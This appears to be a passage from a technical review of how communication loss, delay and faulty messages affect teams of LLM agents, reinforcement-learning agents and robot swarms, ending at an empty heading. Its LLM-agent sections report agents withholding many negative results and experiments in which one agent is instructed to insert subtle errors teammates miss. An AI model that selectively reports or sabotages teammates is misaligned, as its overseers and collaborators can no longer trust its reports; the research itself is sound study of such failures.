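Deeper searches now need fewer neighbors, because longer hypotheses give each result more chances to rule them out. For a toy task with L = 16, b = 2, m = 1 and T = 4, the threshold is 2 × 16 × 0.693 ÷ 4, or about 5.5. In the second task, agents look for a faulty combination of settings in software from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. With L = 46 and T = 6, the threshold is about 10.6.

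These figures use the small-mqₜ approximation. Without it, they fall to 5.1 and 10.2. Zheng and colleagues report slightly higher predictions, 6.1 and 10.9, which match the exact sum if results from neighbors start to count only in the second round. Either way, the toy task needs about 5 or 6 neighbors of a possible 39, and the aircraft task about 10 or 11.

The theory also assumes that agents choose their tests at random and independently, and that they use their whole testing budget.

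### Rule-based agents and language models

Zheng and colleagues first tested the theory on agents that follow fixed rules and always share their results. They used the toy task, the aircraft task and a physics task, in which agents work out which 4 of 16 possible forces govern a moving object. The measured thresholds closely matched the predictions, with concordance of 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. The match was least close on the physics task, where agents needed on average 17% more neighbors than predicted.

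They then tested groups of 40 language-model agents, which chose their own experiments and decided what to delete. In one condition, software automatically passed every result to the agent's neighbors. In another, the agents decided what to report and to which neighbors. The table gives the measured threshold for the automatic condition first, then for the condition where agents chose what to report.

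| Agents | Toy task | Aircraft task | Physics task | Negative results reported when agents chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 6.1 | 10.9 | 6.1 | All |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.6 → 12.8 | 12.8 → 17.7 | 8.8 → 13.9 | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6 → 16.0 | 12.9 → 29.2 | 8.3 → 17.1 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4 → 7.9 | 10.5 → 12.9 | 11.0 → 13.0 | 72.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.9 → 7.1 | 10.1 → 13.7 | 8.2 → 8.5 | 84.3% |

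The thresholds are rough, because Zheng and colleagues tested only five degrees (0, 8, 16, 24 and 39) on six versions of each task and drew straight lines between the results. No model clearly beat the theory, although a few came close to it.

Most of the rise in the free condition seems to come from agents leaving out many of their results, particularly negative ones. They rarely lied, even though the instructions allowed it (no more than 1.2% of reports were false). If agents report only half of their negative results, each link carries about half as many useful refutations, so the group should need about twice as many links. Qwen3.5-9B agents reported 36% of their negative results, which would imply 2.8 times as many links, but they needed 2.1 to 2.4 times as many. Telling the agents to maximize their individual performance instead of the team's made little difference.

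GPT-6 Luna's agents also duplicated each other's work more when they reasoned for longer, because they converged on the same promising tests. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, the average number of different literals they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 in the aircraft task and from 14.2 to 8.8 in the physics task. This usually raised the threshold.

With more reasoning, individual agents were at least as likely to finish the search as before, so this result doesn't mean that the group got worse. A high threshold means wrong hypotheses are hard to clear from the group as a whole, which may not matter much if each agent can find the answer by itself.

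### What a partial cut does to a search

Zheng and colleagues also estimate the chance of success, assuming the group finally picks at random from one right hypothesis and all the wrong ones that remain. In the toy task, 40 agents start with 8 hypotheses each, so there are about 320 wrong ones. The exact growth factors give these results.

| Neighbors per agent | Wrong hypotheses at the end, per one at the start | Estimated success |
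|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.000001 | 99.97% |
| 30 | 0.00004 | 99% |
| 20 | 0.002 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 2% |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 8 | 0.04% |

Cutting each agent's neighbors from 39 to 30 lowers the success rate by about one percentage point, and cutting them from 30 to 20 lowers it by about 42 more. Success falls steeply well above the critical degree of 5 because wrong hypotheses have to nearly disappear within four rounds, not just become less common. These success rates are probably too low for real groups, because the estimate ignores what agents learn from their own tests and because a group can succeed as soon as one member finds the answer. In simulations with 80 rule-based agents, the change from failure to success became steeper as the search got longer.

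An operator who removes links gradually could therefore see almost no effect for a long time and wrongly conclude that the group doesn't depend on communication. How many links a group can lose before it degrades depends on the agents. In the aircraft task, Qwen3.5-9B agents that chose what to report needed 29 of their 39 neighbors to keep wrong hypotheses from multiplying, so they could lose only about a quarter of their links. GPT-6 Luna agents could lose almost two thirds. Needle and chain searches have no such threshold.

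The formula for d_c doesn't include the size of the group, so a large group needs no more neighbors per agent than a small one. If 40 fully linked agents split into five isolated groups of eight, each agent still has seven neighbors, and wrong hypotheses in the toy task still shrink, though more slowly. Averaging sensors split the same way would end up with up to five different answers.

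## Trained teams when messages are lost, late or wrong

The agents in Zheng and colleagues' searches either followed fixed rules or ran on general-purpose language models. Many teams of robots and game characters instead learn their behavior by trial and error, and can come to depend on messages more than the task requires.

### Learning together and acting apart

In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, each agent's policy is usually a neural network that turns the agent's observations into an action. The agents repeat a task, often for millions of steps, while a learning algorithm adjusts the networks to make choices that led to a high team reward more likely. This is harder than training one agent because a single team reward doesn't show which agent earned it, and every agent has to adapt to teammates that are also changing.

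The standard solution is *centralized training with decentralized execution*. During training, the algorithm can use information that no single agent has. In the version used in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025), an extra network takes every agent's observations as input and estimates how much reward the team can expect. The algorithm uses these estimates to evaluate each agent's choices. After training, the agents no longer need the extra network, and each acts on its own observations and any messages it receives.

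Agents can learn conventions this way without sending messages. Suppose six units win a battle only if they all attack the same enemy. Training can teach each of them to attack the leftmost one, a rule they can follow without communicating. Two widely used methods, QMIX and MAPPO, train teams that don't communicate in this way.

Agents can also learn what to send. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) traces this work to two systems from 2016, DIAL and CommNet. DIAL passed training signals back through the channel, so training could adjust the sender's messages based on the receiver's errors. CommNet pooled all the agents' messages in a central module. In both systems, messages were lists of numbers that got their meaning only through training.

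Signals that agents invent during training may be useless outside their team. Toquebiau and colleagues built teams of four by mixing agents from separate training runs. Teams whose agents had invented their own signals did clearly worse the more mixed they were, while teams that didn't communicate did only slightly worse.

### Deleting messages and never having them

Researchers measure a team's dependence on messages in two ways. They can train a team with messages and then delete them, which shows how much those agents rely on the channel. They can also train a new team without messages, which gives the agents a chance to find other ways to coordinate. Researchers call both results "no communication", but the scores can be very different.

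Hill and colleagues ran both tests, though on different versions of their task. Two agents on a grid must each reach and stand on a different goal. In the simplest design, each agent can send one bit per step. On a 6 × 6 grid where both agents could see everything, a trained pair succeeded 89.4% of the time. When Hill and colleagues replaced every message with a 0, the pair still succeeded 88.6% of the time. On a 10 × 10 grid where agents could see only two cells away, pairs trained without messages never succeeded, while pairs trained with one-bit messages succeeded 30.8% of the time. In another design, each agent simulated its own next three steps and sent a summary of this plan. Those pairs succeeded 99.9% of the time.

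Neither test gives a clean measure of what messages are worth. A pair that receives a constant 0 is still receiving a valid message, one that it has learned to act on. And the score of 0% probably says more about the training than about silence. One agent could search the grid along a fixed route and stop at the first goal it finds, while the other follows the same route from the far end, and they would stop at different goals. (Hill and colleagues' agents remembered only their last four observations, which would make it harder to keep to a route.)

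Agents that have a channel don't always learn to use it, either. When Hill and colleagues allowed more than three different symbols, or more than one symbol per step, no pair of agents got above 1%. The simple design failed to learn even when each agent could see only its teammate's goal, which gave the pair a strong reason to communicate.

In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) found a case where sharing more information made a team much worse. Their teams fought battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with each agent controlling one of five units whose types changed from game to game. With one set of units, a silent QMIX team won 61.7% of its battles, while a team whose members broadcast everything they saw won 18.4%. Pynadath and Tambe proved that an ideal team never does worse by sharing its observations, but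 the broadcasting agents had about five times as many inputs and only three million steps to learn which ones mattered.

Messages had little to add here in any case. A QMIX team that could see the entire battlefield had a win rate of 64.8%, only 3 percentage points higher than the silent team's. Bae and colleagues' team had the highest win rate, 67.9%, using message rules that a language model had written before training began.

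| Task | Agents | With messages | Messages deleted after training | Trained without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals, 6 × 6 grid, full view | 2 | 89.4% | 88.6% | Not reported |
| Two goals, 6 × 6 grid, limited view | 2 | 31.9% | 30.3% | Not reported |
| Two goals, 10 × 10 grid, limited view | 2 | 30.8% (one bit), 99.9% (plans) | Not reported | 0% |
| Two goals, 15 × 15 grid, limited view | 2 | 12.2% (one bit), 96.5% (plans) | Not reported | 0% |
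| StarCraft II, random Terran units | 5 | 18.4% (all observations), 67.9% (designed messages) | Not reported | 61.7% |
| StarCraft II, random Zerg units | 5 | 6.8% (all observations), 42.2% (designed messages) | Not reported | 34.8% |

Teams trained without messages do badly when agents need facts that only their teammates have. Toquebiau and colleagues compared methods on five tasks with two or four agents, and the silent teams came last on all five. In one task, each agent has to reach a landmark that only its partner knows, much like the two-bit problem. But better training can improve silent teams' scores. In a task where four agents hunt prey, silent agents that practiced describing what they saw in simple words did better than ordinary silent agents, even though they never sent the descriptions.

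Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, ran a test that falls between the two. Their agents each control a few joints of one simulated robot and do most of their learning inside a learned model of it. They exchanged messages inside the model but not in any episode outside it. With a four-legged robot split among four agents, the silent team scored 1,657 and the communicating team 1,574, a difference well within the variation between runs. With a two-legged robot split between two agents, reward fell from 2,527 to 982. The three silent runs had a standard deviation of 1,303, so at least one of them must have scored above 1,700. Silence seems to have made learning unreliable without making good performance impossible. Shmueli and Shperberg note that to find out whether the task needs messages, they would have to train the model without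 them too.

### How quickly a trained team fails

*MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of 3 to 20 agents on ten tasks, then dropped between 10% and 100% of their messages at random. On several tasks, teams that had trained with full communication started well, but their win rates fell sharply once they lost more than 20% to 30% of their messages.

In one of these tasks, a StarCraft battle called Corridor, six units fight 24 weaker enemies in a narrow passage. A MAPPO team that never had messages won 77% of its battles, though it needed longer to learn and won only 42% after half of its four million training steps. Zuo and colleagues summarize each team's results by the area under its curve of win rate against message loss, which would be close to 1 for a team that always won however many messages it lost. The area was only 0.074 for a team trained to broadcast everything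 with a method called MASIA. Testing that team alone by deleting its messages would therefore wrongly suggest that the battle depends on communication.

Zuo and colleagues also taught teams to give up most of their messages. They first train a team with full communication, then estimate how much each message is worth:

value of a message = expected reward with it − expected reward if teammates act without it

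A second round of training shrinks messages of low value and penalizes any change in how the agents rate their possible actions. Without the penalty, a ten-unit team's win rate fell from about 95% to below 30% as its messages disappeared. With it, the team cut its communication by more than 95% and won about as often as before. It still won about 90% of its battles when about 80% of messages were lost, and its area was 0.808, compared with 0.191 for the best of the other methods.

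A team that rarely communicates can still depend on its channel, so message counts can be a poor guide to the damage a cut would do. In the Hallway task, four agents walk down corridors of different lengths and score only if they all reach the end at the same moment. Each sees only its own position. After the second round of training, the agents used no more than about 3% of their original communication and succeeded nearly every time, but their area was only 0.554, so losing the few remaining messages did real damage.

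Other teams tolerate heavy message loss without being trained for it. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes four agents that learned to steer around each other with perfect communication. They still reached their goals without collisions with communication disabled for 75% of an episode, but had trouble at 95%. The agents plan several moves ahead and refine the plan whenever messages get through. Occasional updates are enough because a teammate's recent course still predicts its current position fairly well.

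### Six faults and three tasks

*AgentComm-Bench* covers a wider range of faults, including late and false messages. Its agents follow hand-written rules, so it tests how messages fit into a task rather than what agents have learned. Bansal and Gangwani placed four agents on a 20 × 20 grid and applied each of six faults at 11 levels of severity, running 30 episodes per condition. The table gives average scores at the highest severity for agents that send each message once.

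| Fault | Navigation (targets reached) | Object detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 95.8 |
| Messages 500 milliseconds late | 65.8% | 95.8 |
| Clocks up to 10 steps apart | 52.2% | 95.8 |
| 80% packet loss | 10.0% | 95.8 |
| Bandwidth reduced by 100% | 3.6% | 95.8 |
| Information not refreshed for 20 steps | 2.5% | 14.0 |
| 40% of observations corrupted | About 49% | 14.0 |
| No messages at all | 3.6% | 95.8 |

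(The 49% is an estimate. Bansal and Gangwani report that the six faults lowered the navigation score by 68.4% on average, which implies about 49% for corrupted observations, but their appendix puts the drop from this fault at more than 90%.)

The experiment's design makes the collapse in the navigation results inevitable, because each agent has 50 steps to reach three targets and learns what those targets are only from the coordinator's messages.

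The agents also seem to make poor use of the messages that do arrive. At 80% loss, one message in five gets through, so an agent that remembered its last target would wait about four extra steps for each new one. Under the 500-millisecond delay, agents act on information 10 to 15 steps old and still reach 65.8% of their targets. The score of 10.0% at 80% loss therefore suggests that agents lose track of their target whenever a message goes missing. A few lines of code to store the target would probably have prevented most of the drop in score.

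In the third task, the search for hidden targets, a coordinator tells each agent which zones to visit. When this information is 20 steps out of date, the agents find about 8.7% of the targets, compared with 20.7% when they get no messages. Presumably they keep heading for the wrong zones, while agents that wander at random cover new ground.

### Why false reports stick

In the object-detection task, stale or conflicting reports are far worse than missing ones because of how the system combines them. Each agent fills in a map of 400 cells, with a 1 wherever it has detected an object and a 0 everywhere else. For each cell, the system takes the largest number on any agent's map.

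Under this rule, delay, packet loss and lack of bandwidth had no effect, because a map that never arrives can't lower any number and each agent already detects the objects in its own quarter of the scene. But if one map has a false 1 in a cell, the combined map has it too, however many other agents correctly put a 0 there.

The score of 14.0 suggests that false reports had filled the entire map. Each scene contains 30 objects. If the system reports an object in all 400 cells, it finds every real object, but only 30 of its 400 reports are right, or 7.5%. F1 is then

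2 × 7.5 × 100 ÷ (7.5 + 100) = 14.0

which is exactly the score that Bansal and Gangwani report. They also found the same 14.0 when information was only four steps old. So 14.0 is close to the worst result this rule can produce, and it doesn't show how much harm a moderate number of false reports would do.

If the system instead accepted an object only when most agents reported it, it would reject a single false report, but it would also reject true ones, because only one agent can see each quarter of the scene. A more suitable rule might accept reports about a quarter only from the agent that watches it. Bansal and Gangwani suggest a "circuit breaker" that stops agents from combining reports when the channel becomes unreliable. In this task, that would bring the score back to 95.8 if the agents could tell when to use it.

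### Sending twice

The simplest protection against lost messages is to send each one more than once. If the channel loses a fraction p of messages and losses are independent, both copies are lost with probability p². At 80% loss, that probability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so 36% of messages get through instead of 20%. At that loss rate, sending twice raised the share of targets that Bansal and Gangwani's navigating agents reached from 10.0% to 21.9%. It helped more at 40% loss, where it reduced the effective loss to 16%.

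| Packet loss | Pattern of losses | Sent once | Sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Independent | 55.0% | 86.1% |
| 40% | In bursts | 58.3% | 68.3% |
| 80% | Independent | 10.0% | 21.9% |
| 80% | In bursts | 8.3% | 17.5% |

Real radio links often fail in bursts, for example while a robot is behind a wall. In the burst model, the channel switches between a good state that loses 2% of messages and a bad state that loses 95%, and it usually stays in the same state from one step to the next. Two copies of a message sent together in the bad state will probably both be lost. Spreading the copies out in time would help but add some delay.

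Second copies also use bandwidth. When Bansal and Gangwani allowed both methods the same number of bits, the agents that sent twice had to cut each message in half, which left out targets in half of the grid. On a perfect channel, these agents reached 34.2% of their targets, compared with 96.7% for agents that sent whole messages once. At 80% loss the two methods were almost level, at 11.4% and 10.0%.

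That trade-off comes mostly from a wasteful message format. Each message uses 400 32-bit numbers, or 12,800 bits, to identify one of 400 cells, when nine bits would be enough. A coordinator could then send ten copies in far less space than one message takes now. At 80% loss, all ten would be lost only 11% of the time, assuming losses are independent.

### Discounting old messages

Repeating a message doesn't help when its information is stale, since every copy is equally out of date. Bansal and Gangwani therefore give less weight to older messages. A message τ steps old gets a weight proportional to e^(−λτ), where λ sets how fast the weight falls with age. They set λ to 0.3, so a message five steps old counts 22% as much as a new one, and one ten steps old counts 5% as much.

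They tested this on object detection with values of λ from 0 to 2, and the score stayed at 14.0 every time because the combining rule picks the largest number in each cell and does not use the weights. In navigation, an agent reads its target from a single message, so there are no reports to weigh against each other. The benchmark was therefore not a fair test of discounting. Discounting could well work with a rule that averages reports, where an old false report would count for less as newer ones came in.

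### Practicing with a bad channel

A learning team can also train under the conditions it will face. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* summarizes three earlier methods. Message-Dropout randomly removes teammates' messages during training, so agents can't rely on any one message arriving. TMC stores messages in a buffer, which helps when later ones are lost. DACOM, designed for slow networks, lets agents learn how long to wait for a late message before acting. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) takes a newer approach, training a neural network to fill in missing messages.

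Training with fewer messages from the start is risky because agents must learn to cooperate and to do without information at the same time. Zuo and colleagues trained three-unit StarCraft teams at several communication rates, and the teams did significantly worse as the rate fell. The researchers therefore train with full communication first and remove messages afterwards. However, these teams trained for only one million steps, a quarter as long as in the main experiments, and silent training on Corridor also took a long time to show benefits. The restricted teams might have caught up with more practice.

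### When a teammate is wrong

None of these methods helps much if the sender makes mistakes, because even a perfect channel would then deliver a false message. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how teams of language models cope with one faulty member. It used six existing systems of two to five agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now well out of date. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating sentences and judging text quality.

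To create faults, the experimenters either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would make subtle errors on purpose, or intercepted its messages and inserted errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences. They did not warn the other agents.

| Structure | How it works | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | An agent at the top compares or reviews the others' work | 5.5% |
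| Flat | Agents talk back and forth as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchical teams to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer. In one of these systems, two agents debate and a third judges, so if one debater is faulty, the judge still hears from the other. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the solution, and the agents after it had no other version to compare it with. The benefit may therefore come from having a second answer, and a linear team might gain as much from a second writer. Zhou and colleagues' direct link from worker to decision-maker similarly helped by giving the last agent another source of evidence.

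The comparison probably exaggerates the differences between structures, because one linear system and one flat system could only write code, the task that faults harmed most. Faults lowered performance by 22.6% on code, 9.9% on arithmetic, 5.4% on judging texts and 4.7% on translation. One wrong line can stop a program from running, but a translation with one awkward word is still mostly right.

Without faults, the teams beat a single agent by only about 5 points out of 100. One faulty member often erased that advantage, and some teams did worse than a single agent. A more capable model could also make the problem worse. When the experimenters rewrote an agent's instructions to have it make errors its teammates wouldn't notice, performance fell by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o followed those instructions better.

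A few teams improved when the experimenters inserted errors. The largest gain was 12.1%, for the debating system when it judged texts with GPT-3.5.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. They told every agent that it could challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector, an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages on their way to the others. Together, these recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems. But an inspector can only correct messages that pass through it, so a team that relies on one also depends on its connection to the inspector.

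## Robot swarms under packet loss and radio silence

Each robot in a swarm follows local rules, reacting to what it senses, to nearby robots and to its own map. No robot leads the group or sees the whole situation. Designers usually decide in advance what a robot should do when it receives no messages, whereas Zuo and colleagues' game-playing teams had to learn this in training. How much a swarm's performance drops without communication depends on what its messages are for.

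### Covering a map

Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Decentralized Ergodic Coverage for Scalable Multi-Robot Systems in Unknown Time-Varying Environments*, simulated drones that watch over a disaster area. The area is a grid of regions. Some matter more than others because they contain fire or people, and these change during the mission. Each drone repeats the same steps:

1. It measures how important its current region looks, with some error.
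2. It sends the measurement, with its place and time, to any drones in range, and stores the measurements it receives.
3. At regular intervals, it uses the stored measurements to estimate the importance of every region and how uncertain each estimate is. The longer ago the last measurement, the greater the uncertainty.
4. It gives each region a weight, which is the estimated importance plus a multiple of the uncertainty.
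5. It picks a neighboring region at random. If that region's weight is at least as high as the current one's, the drone moves there. If the weight is lower, the drone moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two weights, and otherwise stays where it is.

For example, if a drone's current region has four neighbors and one of them has half that region's weight, the drone moves there with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The full rule also corrects for regions at the edge, which have fewer neighbors. If the weights stayed fixed, the drone would eventually divide its time among the regions in proportion to their weights.

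Only step 2 needs a message. A drone that receives none uses only its own measurements. Regions that only its teammates have visited stay uncertain on its map, so it will probably waste time visiting them too. But it always has somewhere sensible to go, unlike Bansal and Gangwani's navigating agents, which had no targets without messages.

Mendoza and colleagues tested six drones with no communication and with global communication, in which every drone receives messages from every other drone. They also removed two or four drones gradually over the first 900 steps.

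| Drones lost | Steps to cover the map, no messages | Steps to cover the map, global messages | Steps to find an important region, no messages | Steps to find an important region, global messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 228 ± 58 | 201 ± 16 | 31 ± 10 | 35 ± 13 |
| 2 | 283 ± 58 | 277 ± 18 | 42 ± 16 | 52 ± 6 |
| 4 | 329 ± 51 | 331 ± 105 | 67 ± 18 | 69 ± 18 |

Losing drones affected the results more than losing messages did. A full team of six drones took about 13% (27 steps) longer to cover the map when silent, but that gap is less than half the spread of the silent team's results. The silent drones found important regions slightly sooner, also by a margin well within the spread.

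The gap is small partly because the drones share measurements and not plans, so even drones in contact have no information about where the others will go next. Sharing also makes their maps more alike, which may draw them toward the same regions. Drones that can't communicate have different maps and move partly at random, so they tend to spread out anyway. A team that used messages to divide up the map might cover it faster, and cutting communication would then slow the team more.

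However, central control doesn't guarantee better coverage. In a test with 20 drones and global communication, Mendoza and colleagues' method covered a larger map in 351 steps on average. A central planner took 733 because it sent drones toward regions already rated as important and too few to the rest.

Another simulation had 200 drones covering 2,500 regions, with each drone able to reach only teammates within five cells. Each drone had an accurate map of only a small area and mostly stayed there. Their combined visits still matched the importance of regions across the whole grid, although nobody had assigned them areas.

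### Bidding for tasks

Silence should do more damage when robots have to divide up tasks, because two robots that choose the same task waste a trip. The *consensus-based bundle algorithm* (CBBA) prevents this by having the robots hold an auction without a central auctioneer. Aznar, Pujol and Díez (2026) tested several versions of CBBA in a simulated rescue mission in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*.

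Each robot first scores the tasks it knows about. Here the score is 1 divided by the distance to the victim, multiplied by 0.1 if the robot has the wrong equipment. The robot then puts the best few tasks in an ordered list, called its bundle. It needs no messages until the next step, when it sends its scores to its neighbors as bids. The highest bid for each task wins. A robot that loses a task drops it and tries the next one on its list. A robot with no task left wanders until it finds one.

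When robots bid for tasks, a lost bid matters only if it would have changed what the receiver did. Suppose robot A is 4 meters from victim 1 and 5 meters from victim 2, while robot B is 2 meters from victim 1 and 10 meters from victim 2. Both prefer victim 1, and each bids one divided by its distance, so A bids 0.25 and B bids 0.5. B wins, and A goes to victim 2. If B's message is lost, A hears no higher bid, assumes it has won, and both robots go to victim 1. If A's message is lost instead, nothing changes, because B would have won anyway.

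Aznar and colleagues ran 50 trials of 50 simulated minutes each, with 20 robots and 100 victims. Victims expired after 100 seconds, and new ones replaced those rescued or lost. The table gives totals over all trials when no messages were lost.

| Method | When robots communicate | Messages | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent robots | Never | 0 | 21,725 |
| Simple announcements | When a robot chooses or rejects a victim | 435,457 | 21,930 |
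| Plain CBBA | Mainly when a robot's list changes | 271,415 | 21,756 |
| Clustered CBBA | Through the leaders of two clusters | 104,535 | 21,856 |
| CBBA with a behavior tree, periodic | Every 100 seconds | 81,153 | 32,807 |
| CBBA with a behavior tree, event-triggered | After important events, or after a long gap | 27,853 | 31,800 |

(A behavior tree is an ordered set of things to try. Here a robot works on its current task if it can, otherwise looks for a new one, and otherwise wanders.)

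Robots using plain CBBA sent more than 250,000 messages but rescued only 31 more victims than the silent robots. The two best methods rescued about 50% more, but the comparison with the silent robots is unfair because all the CBBA robots knew what equipment each victim needed when they bid, while the silent robots had to travel to each victim to find out. The silent robots made 43,634 failed rescue attempts, against about 23,100 for each of the two best methods. To find out what the messages contributed, the experimenters would have had to remove them from the best methods and change nothing else.

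Losing 30% of messages made almost no difference. The event-triggered robots went from 31,800 rescues to 32,287, and the periodic ones from 32,807 to 31,932. Both changes are smaller than the gap between the two methods without loss, and that gap wasn't statistically significant. At 10% loss, the same two methods stayed well ahead of the others.

One likely reason is that the robots already communicated little. Each event-triggered robot sent about 28 messages in 50 minutes, or one every 108 seconds, and kept to its task between messages. There were also five victims for every robot, so robots had plenty of alternatives to a contested victim. Aznar and colleagues warn that a method that sends few messages should suffer more from each lost message, but this effect does not appear in their totals at 30% loss.

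How robots handled failed actions mattered much more. When half of all movements, inspections and rescues failed, plain CBBA fell to 9,763 rescues, while the silent robots, whose behavior tree let them retry, completed 22,113.

### Surrounding a moving target

In *Shepherd Grid Strategy*, Kriuk and Kriuk (2025) found a clearer breaking point by simulating four interceptor drones pursuing one evasive drone. The interceptors chase the target and form a ring around it. The nearest one then closes in while the others hold the ring. The pursuit succeeds if an interceptor gets within 5 meters of the target in 300 seconds.

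The interceptors use messages to coordinate the ring and the final approach. If a link fails, an interceptor uses its stored copy of the formation and predicts where the target will go. Each place in the ring has a fixed angle and distance from the target, so an interceptor can return to its stored place as long as it can track the target. The group also needs only three of its four interceptors in position before it closes in.

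Without message loss, the interceptors succeeded more than 95% of the time. They succeeded in 85% to 90% of trials at 20% to 40% loss and in more than 80% at losses up to about 60%, but did significantly worse beyond that. Drones that chased the target without a formation succeeded about 65% of the time with a perfect channel and 45% to 50% at moderate loss. (Kriuk and Kriuk also put the formation's advantage at 20 to 25 percentage points at every loss level, which doesn't fit these figures.)

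Unlike a stored formation, which stays valid for as long as the group uses it, a prediction of the target's path goes out of date. The simulated target changed direction every two to five seconds, so longer gaps between messages would make the interceptors' predictions worse. Victims in Aznar and colleagues' mission stayed in one place, so an old message about one could remain useful for more than a minute.

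The coverage, rescue and interception results all come from simulations in which each robot knows its own position. But a real jammer might also block the satellite navigation that outdoor drones often use.

### When a swarm hears too much

Some swarms do better with a shorter communication range. *When less is more* (Talamali, Saha and colleagues, 2021) showed this with 50 Kilobots, robots 3.3 centimeters across that move by vibrating and send short infrared messages. The swarm had to agree on the best of several sites in a one-square-meter arena and switch when a better one appeared.

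Each robot favors one site at a time and has roughly measured its quality. Twice a second, it broadcasts the site's location with a probability equal to the measured quality. A robot that favors a site of quality 0.8 therefore sends a third more messages than one that favors a site of quality 0.6. Every two seconds, each robot picks one received message at random. If the message names a different site, the robot stops favoring its current site and waits for another message. When it receives one, it travels to the site named, measures it and only then starts to broadcast. A robot can also switch to a better site that it finds on its own.

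In both the simulations and the robot experiments, the swarm had agreed on a site of quality 0.6 before a site of quality 0.8 appeared. The swarm switched to the better site every time with a communication range of 10 centimeters, but did not switch reliably when every robot could hear every other. In a simpler simulation with sites of quality 0.7 and 0.8, fully connected swarms of more than ten robots never switched.

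The reason is that a large majority drowns out the few robots that know about the better site. Suppose that one of the 50 robots finds it. If everyone is connected, each of the others hears 48 robots that favor the old site and one that favors the new. The chance that the message it picks is about the new site is

0.8 ÷ (48 × 0.6 + 0.8) = 2.7%

or about one in 37. The finder hears only about the old site, so it loses its opinion almost at once. Even if it has unsettled another robot by then, that robot's next message will probably be about the old site too.

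With a range of 10 centimeters, a robot has only about 1.5 neighbors at a time, so a robot that finds a better site often has no neighbor to contradict it. When it meets just one other robot, it is the more likely one to send a message, because its site is better.

Talamali and colleagues express this competition between messages in equations. In the simplest version, robots switch opinion directly. If X robots favor the new site and Y the old one, then

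robots won by the new site = X × q₁ × aY ÷ (1 + aY)

robots lost to the old site = Y × q₂ × aX ÷ (1 + aX)

per unit of time. Here q₁ and q₂ are the qualities of the new and old sites, and a increases with the square of the communication range. The fraction aY ÷ (1 + aY) can't exceed 1, because a robot's messages have to compete with everyone else's to be read.

For one finder against 49 others, with a = 0.001, the new site wins 0.037 robots per unit of time and loses 0.029, so its support tends to grow. With a = 1, it wins 0.78 and loses 14.7, so the finder changes its mind long before it can recruit anyone. The two rates are equal at a of about 0.007. (These figures leave out robots that discover the new site for themselves.)

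*The Hidden Benefits of Limited Communication and Slow Sensing in Collective Monitoring* (Aust, Talamali and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the effect in a different task, though only in simulation and with two researchers from the earlier study. Fifty simulated Kilobots started out agreeing that the floor was mostly blue, although it was now mostly yellow. The longer their communication range, the less able they were to correct the mistake.

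Aust and colleagues trace the effect to slow recruitment. A robot that had just changed its opinion needed 60 seconds to sample the floor before it broadcast at its full rate, which gave the majority time to change its opinion back. The effect should therefore be weaker in swarms whose new recruits can recruit others immediately.

### When less communication doesn't help

Talamali and colleagues' swarm adapted fastest at an intermediate communication range and more slowly at very short ranges, so the result doesn't mean that silence is best. When robots only had to pass on information, without voting, it spread fastest if they were all connected. Sensors that average their readings also agree faster with more links, provided that messages arrive promptly. Robots with perfect sensors, however, did well without communicating, presumably because each could identify the best site for itself.

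The advantage also depends on how the robots use the messages they receive. *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023) compared communication ranges of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 meters in simulation. A honeybee-inspired swarm finished its task faster with longer ranges. When robots instead passed on numbered versions of their beliefs, longer ranges caused more conflicts in swarms of more than 60 robots.

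Other experiments show what happens when robots have too few links. March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023), in *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, worked with up to 35 real Kilobots that ignored messages from more than 7 centimeters away. A robot with no opinion adopts site j with probability

(1 − λ)πⱼ + λfⱼ

where πⱼ is its chance of discovering the site alone, fⱼ is the share of the robots it hears that favor the site, and λ is how much it relies on others. The robots reached strong agreement only if they were crowded enough, and moved enough, for messages to spread beyond each robot's immediate neighbors. A sparse swarm that relied mostly on imitation would have little to imitate.

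Robots may be able to overcome poor communication by changing how they move. The simplest swarms wander at random. In *Collective Decision Making in Communication-Constrained Environments* (2022), robots that took communication conditions into account when moving reached agreement more successfully than robots that moved at random, even where conditions were the same everywhere.

Physical robots can also reach decisions when messages are lost by accident. In *Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots* (2024), each robot in swarms of 5 to 10 was meant to receive every message, but enough messages were lost that the robots' beliefs diverged. The swarms still reached decisions faster with a strategy called soft feedback than with the alternatives.

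### Choosing at random

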